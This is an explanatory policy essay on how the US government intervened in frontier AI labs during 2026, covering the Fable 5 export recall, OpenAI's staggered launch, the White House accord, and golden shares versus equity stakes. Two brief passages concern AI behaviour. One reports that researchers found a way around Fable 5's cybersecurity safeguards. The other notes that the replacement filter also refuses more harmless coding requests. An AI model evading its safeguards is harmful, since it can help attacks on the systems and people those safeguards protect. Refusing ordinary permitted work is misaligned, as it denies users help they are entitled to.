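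The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's account as given by David Sacks, by then a former White House official. Sacks said that the flaw was grave and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor weaknesses in software, which less capable models, including a competitor's, could also find.

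The law is also in dispute. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but covered all foreigners. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also has to show that the company "releases" technology to them. Fable 5 users get answers but never see the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

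Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own systems on the model's answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, and much stronger than the case for the supply-chain designation. But he points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover such access.

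Anthropic negotiated, while a company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised designated agencies wider pre-release access, technical staff to help their evaluators, prompt notice of serious bypasses and computing power for government research.

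Some officials probably acted in good faith to prevent cyberattacks, which is a safety aim. But the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. The recall also took a tool away from defenders of computer systems, and the order barred the company's foreign researchers from the model just when it needed a fix.

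Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls also gave the government something close to the power to shut down a model without a new statute. They had this effect only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A lab that verified citizenship could have kept serving its American customers, including dangerous ones.

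### OpenAI's staggered launch

The White House's cyber policy office and its science and technology office then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

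OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it announced a limited preview at the government's request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company said it had told officials about the partners' participation. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and cited a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer.

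The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model while OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the company had permission for a general release the next day. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

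Officially, then, the government used no legal authority, and there was no order to challenge. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But Anthropic, its main rival, had lost two models to an export order two weeks earlier. OpenAI could have refused, but it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business.

This was the most sensible of the June interventions as a safety measure. Officials acted before the launch, testers had time to work, and the general release slipped by about two weeks. It is less reassuring that no one outside the process knows what result would have led officials to ask for a longer delay.

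### The September accord

On September 29 Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

The pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including independent board oversight and outside checks. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The pact allows for future laws or regulations.

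*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By December 31, each company must have formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of the deadlines requires the auditors to complete any work.

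The accord has the broadest safety aim of anything the government tried in 2026, but it is the least enforceable. Companies pick and pay their own auditors. The published commitments give officials no power to stop a release, even if an auditor finds something alarming. A signatory that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president, which may well matter after June, but it faces no fine or enforcement procedure.

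### Escalation out of order

The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to proceed in three stages. The first is visibility, through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which officials must approve some deployments, decide who counts as a trusted user and restrict the release of weights. The third is operational integration, with classified development work, dependence on defense contracts and priority access to chips and power. The Review expects outright nationalization to become a serious option only if these measures disappoint the government or a crisis strikes.

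Elements of all three stages appeared in 2026, but in roughly the reverse order. Claude was already running on classified networks before the February ultimatum, and by May the Pentagon had agreements to put eight companies' AI on such networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Conditional permission followed in June with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Mandatory federal visibility, which was supposed to be the easy first step, still did not exist in December, because the schemes that followed Biden's rescinded reporting duty are all voluntary.

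The government's control also did not grow steadily. Its most forceful intervention in a model's release lasted 18 days, and three months later the government asked the industry to govern itself.

The Cairo Review also suggests that control will advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, which fits the record much better. The Pentagon applied a procurement law to an American company in a contract dispute, and Commerce applied an export rule to a chatbot. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that officials bypassed their own ten-day-old voluntary framework and used the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had a stake in the matter because it invests in Anthropic and sells it computing. The Cairo Review expects such ties to make cloud companies informal regulators.

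The government can also use improvised powers to push labs toward either weaker or stronger limits. In February it punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its model, and in June it withdrew the company's models because it thought the limits were too weak. A lab facing both demands learns to stay on good terms with officials rather than to be careful.

This is also why labs find it hard to refuse voluntary terms. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and constant consultation around major launches, regardless of the June order's terms. A formal licence would at least have written criteria, and a lab could appeal the decision.

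If Washington can withdraw an American model overnight, foreign businesses have a reason to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best come from China. CEPA reports that the recall angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The Cairo Review makes the same argument but gives no usage figures, so the size of the shift is unknown. Any shift would be bad for safety, because nobody can recall a downloaded model or repair its safeguards remotely.

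### The two forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the government would start to intervene in 2026 and that alarming capabilities would be the trigger. The capability was hacking, as he thought it might be. Much of the rest of his forecast has not happened. The labs remain rivals that decide on their own training runs, and there is no joint venture under a single chain of command. He predicted a somber mood at the White House, but in September it was closer to celebration. His window for The Project runs from late 2026 to 2028, so his forecast is at most behind schedule.

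Cheng and Katzke's predictions have been more accurate so far. They expected private ownership to survive while the government tried one lever after another, putting national security ahead of safety. That fairly describes the year, although Trump did show interest in public equity stakes in June. They also expected the government to avoid slowing frontier development. It delayed or withdrew finished models but did not interfere with training. Cheng thought policymakers would need three to five years to catch up, but Washington was restricting individual models within two.

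The Fable 5 recall is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that ordinary regulation would be far too slow for a crisis. Commerce acted three days after the model's release, which shows that the government can move quickly without owning or merging labs. But the decision rested on disputed evidence and doubtful law, and Commerce reversed it within three weeks. Cheng and Katzke's claim that levers will nearly always be enough has not yet been tested in a real emergency.

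The Pentagon spent most of 2026 in court defending its decision to blacklist Anthropic, one of the strongest labs. That decision fits poorly with both forecasts, which assumed that a government anxious about military superiority would seek closer ties with such labs.

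## Whether a golden share or an equity stake would do the job better

A golden share or an equity stake could give the government a vote inside a lab, which none of its interventions in 2026 did. The government has recently acquired both in other industries.

### How a golden share works

A golden share is a separate class of share, and the company's charter lists the decisions that need its holder's consent. The holder can block those decisions however much stock the other shareholders own. The British government made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when it sold off utilities and defence companies but wanted to keep a say in them, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's briefing *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*. Britain still has golden shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, as Hult reports in *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*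 (2025).

Golden shares were almost unknown in the United States until June 2025, when President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. PublicSource reports that the risk of the deal being permanently blocked forced Nippon to improve its offer, partly by adding a golden share. Nippon's head, Eiji Hashimoto, said the share was his company's idea and left the company "sufficient managerial freedom".

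The share lets the government appoint and remove one director and block certain decisions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025), Hult and AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) between them list these:

- cutting the investment that Nippon promised
- closing production facilities
- moving production or jobs out of the country
- moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, or the whole company abroad
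- changing the company's name

The veto belongs to Trump personally for as long as he is president. The charter requires written consent from him or his representative, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. After that the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, although a White House official said that future presidents could take it for themselves, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump delegated the veto to an under secretary of commerce and put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board, although Holland & Knight had described that seat as one for an independent director.

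R Street reports that the administration once used its golden share to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street, which favors free markets, considers this political interference. But Trump wrote in his letter that the share's purpose was to keep American plants open, so officials used it much as they had said they would.

A golden share in a lab could require government consent to start a training run above a certain size, release a model or move its weights to another site. Nobody seems to have published a draft with these terms. A simple veto is weak for security, but a term of the US Steel golden share could be adapted. Washington can block cuts to Nippon's promised investment, and it could similarly block a lab from cutting its security budget below an agreed level. For a lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, the subsidiary could issue the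 share. The shipbuilder Austal did something similar in 2025, when it gave the Australian government information and veto rights over its defence subsidiary.

A golden share's veto would work only if the lab asked for consent. A lab that described a dangerous training run as routine research might not ask, so the government would still need someone inside the lab who could check. The charter would also need to define a large training run, and a fixed threshold would become outdated just as it would in a statute.

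By ECGI's count, the EU's top court issued 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013 and upheld only two of the arrangements. The court objected to broad, indefinite and discretionary vetoes, but in a Belgian energy case it accepted that a government could justify special rights if they were limited in scope and open to court review. The rulings rest on the free movement of capital within Europe and don't bind American courts, but they are a sensible guide to drafting a golden share.

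European governments gave up their golden shares most readily where they had another way to protect the same interest. Britain dropped its shares in water and electricity companies, which already had regulators, while Germany, which had no other safeguard, fought for years to keep its special rights in Volkswagen. No American agency licenses frontier models, so a golden share would fill a gap. If Congress created such an agency, the share would probably become much less useful.

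China's golden shares are harder to assess. State-backed entities have taken small stakes, called special management shares, in companies such as the social network Weibo, and reportedly in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The shares give these entities authority over key decisions, but Beijing can already discipline the companies through regulation and informal pressure. The shares therefore probably add access more than power, because an insider can hear of a plan and object before the company announces it. ECGI suggests that the known holdings may be only the visible part of a wider network of state influence, which makes the shares' own effect hard to isolate.

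### How many votes a stake would bring

An equity stake can come with no control. In 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares, according to *The Shareholder's Brake* by the newsletter writer scenarica. betterthanrandom's *Wind of change* describes the stake as a passive holding with no board seats or voting rights. The government paid $20.47 a share and the price later reached about $120, so the stake has been an excellent investment, but it provides very little oversight. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* goes further, calling the deal corporate capture that weakens the state's ability to direct economic development.

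Even a large voting stake in Anthropic might not give a government much control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the share structure in the company's October filing. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. Neither share has any claim on profits. The public buys Class A shares, which together have the other 49.9 percent of the vote, however many exist. Anthropic completed its public offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), so these rules now govern a listed company.

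If the 49.9 percent were spread evenly over all the ordinary shares, a government with 5 percent of them would have about 2.5 percent of the vote (0.05 × 49.9), and one with 50 percent would have about 25 percent. The true figures depend on the kind of share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own about 28 percent of the company between them and hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. With those shares excluded, a 5 percent stake in the company would carry about 3.5 percent of the vote if held as Class A and none if held as Class N. Even a government that owned every Class A share would lose whenever most of the founders agreed with each other.

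The general vote also elects only three of the seven directors, because the trust chooses the other four. Shareholders don't normally vote on training runs, so a government with ordinary shares would have to persuade the board first.

A golden share would avoid this arithmetic, because its veto power wouldn't depend on the size of the holding. The trust's share already works this way. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. A government would need to ensure that nobody could remove its golden share by amendment without its consent.

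### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund. AI companies would voluntarily give it shares, and it would pay dividends to Americans. On June 5 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Sam Altman then took an offer of OpenAI shares to administration officials, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Wu. R Street puts the offer at 5 percent.

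Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Giving the government 5 percent of their shares, perhaps non-voting, would be a cheap way to get it if officials then treated them more gently for years.

Senator Sanders's bill, introduced on June 18, would give the government far more. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue would have to issue it enough new stock to give it half of every class. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as the votes allowed. The president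 would nominate the commission's members from congressional lists, and the Senate would confirm them. The directors it elected would have to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare even where this hurt profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, quotes him saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

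The bill contains no specific veto over training or release, so the commission would have to act through boards and shareholder votes. Exactly half the votes can block a resolution but can't pass one alone. Under the rule about every class of shares, Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second founder share and a second trust share to the Treasury. If the votes in each class then divided equally, the government would have half of the general vote, rather than 25 percent, and half the say over the trust's directors.

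Another clause, which could matter more for safety, bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This is a normal protection for competition, but it might prevent the commission from making rival labs slow down together. Aschenbrenner wanted government control partly because he doubted that the labs would ever do that on their own.

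Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not become law when Wu wrote in November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Neither Trump's remarks nor Altman's offer seems to have led to a government stake in a frontier lab by early December.

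Wu asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's economic gains and, separately, which strengthen public oversight. Altman's offer mainly addresses the first question, Sanders's bill tries to address both, and a golden share helps only with the second. Much of the debate about dividends is therefore irrelevant to someone concerned with training and release decisions, except where dividends affect those decisions.

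### An owner that also regulates

Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, defends letting companies pay tax in shares because it aligns the Treasury with investors who want to preserve the value of their stock. That alignment helps with tax collection but is a serious drawback for safety, because a government that profits from a lab's share price has a reason to approve releases quickly and to be sceptical of evidence for delay.

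The payments would be large enough for voters to notice. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If a long delay in releasing models cut the companies' value by a tenth, each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns about equity stakes using the example of Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. The stakes don't seem to have made these companies greener, and the essay argues that the Norwegian government's dependence on them has held it back from climate action. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that the US government already buys from AI companies, taxes them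 and investigates them. He thinks it can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them.

Sanders's bill tries to limit the conflict. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. This might protect the commission, but members of Congress would still have to explain to constituents why their payments were smaller. A golden share with no claim on profits removes most of the financial temptation but leaves political ones, such as wanting an American lab to release a model before a Chinese one.

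R Street worries mainly about political control. It argues that even a minority stake becomes a powerful means of control once politicians use it to influence business decisions, and it asks whether the executive branch would shape model outputs and content policies. One of its examples is the carmaker Renault. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. The larger stake, together with a law that doubled the votes of long-term shareholders, let the government defeat a resolution to keep one vote per share.

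This is a fair warning about a technology that people use to form their opinions. But R Street is wrong that the size of the holding doesn't matter, since France had to buy more shares to get its way. R Street also calls any partial stake a golden share, which obscures the difference between a general vote and a short list of vetoes. A veto over training and release gives officials no direct authority over a model's answers, although they could threaten to delay a release until the lab changed those answers. The events of June 2026 suggest that officials could make that threat without owning anything.

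Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Sanders's bill gives this some support, since it would make the commission publish its votes at least every quarter, whereas the public never learned what test result would have led officials to delay GPT-5.6 further. But Congress could attach the same publication rule to a licence or a golden share, so this is a weak reason to prefer equity.

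### The routes side by side

The table compares a golden share covering training and release decisions, an ordinary voting stake, and government orders, contracts and licences, which require no ownership.

| | Golden share | Equity stake | Control without ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decisions on the charter's list | Shareholder votes, plus influence through directors | Whatever the law, order or contract covers |
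| Speed | Immediate refusal, if the lab asks first | Slow, through elections and board meetings | Hours for an emergency order, possibly years for a new law |
| Information | What the charter requires, plus a director's access | Public accounts, and more with a board seat | Reports, tests and resident evaluators |
| Legal basis | Charter and an agreement with the company | Purchase, gift or statute | Existing statutes, contracts or new law |
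| Consent | Usually necessary | Necessary for a gift, but not under a statute like Sanders's | Necessary for contracts and voluntary schemes, but not for orders |
| Court review | Largely untested in the US | Ordinary company law | Available against formal orders, hard to get against pressure |
| Durability | Potentially permanent | Until the government sells | Until the law expires or policy changes |
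| Conflict of interest | Mostly political | Financial and political | Mostly political, plus the government's interests as a customer |

The golden share's biggest weakness is that it needs the company's consent. Nippon accepted one because it needed approval for a takeover, but a lab that isn't selling itself to a foreign buyer doesn't need that approval. At Anthropic, the founders' share could defeat most proposals put to shareholders. The government would have to offer something valuable, perhaps a large contract, or get Congress to override the charter. But a Congress willing to do that could pass a licensing law instead, which would also cover labs that don't yet exist. A golden share binds only the company that issued it, and that company's researchers could leave to start another.

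Contracts can also give an outsider more control than shares do. Zinner and Beacon Bot note that Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that give them rights their non-voting shares don't, including conditions on when the company can draw financing. The Pentagon is in a similar position as a customer, and would gain little from 5 percent of the stock.

The best argument for the golden share is its durability. Duties based on the Defense Production Act can lapse with a budget deal, and a president can abandon a voluntary scheme overnight. A charter right can outlast both. It would also outlast the officials who negotiated it, so the drafters would have to be comfortable with any future holder, including one who wanted the lab to move faster. Equity can be just as hard to undo, and Klaassen criticizes the federal government's recent stakes for having no exit strategy.

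Cheng and Katzke count golden shares and minority stakes among their levers of soft nationalization, so a government wouldn't have to choose just one. Resident evaluators could supply the information that a veto holder lacks, and a statute could set the criteria for using the veto and let the lab appeal. A golden share could also turn existing promises into lasting duties. For example, Anthropic promised wider pre-release access when Commerce lifted its export controls in June, and its charter could require government consent before the company withdraws that access.
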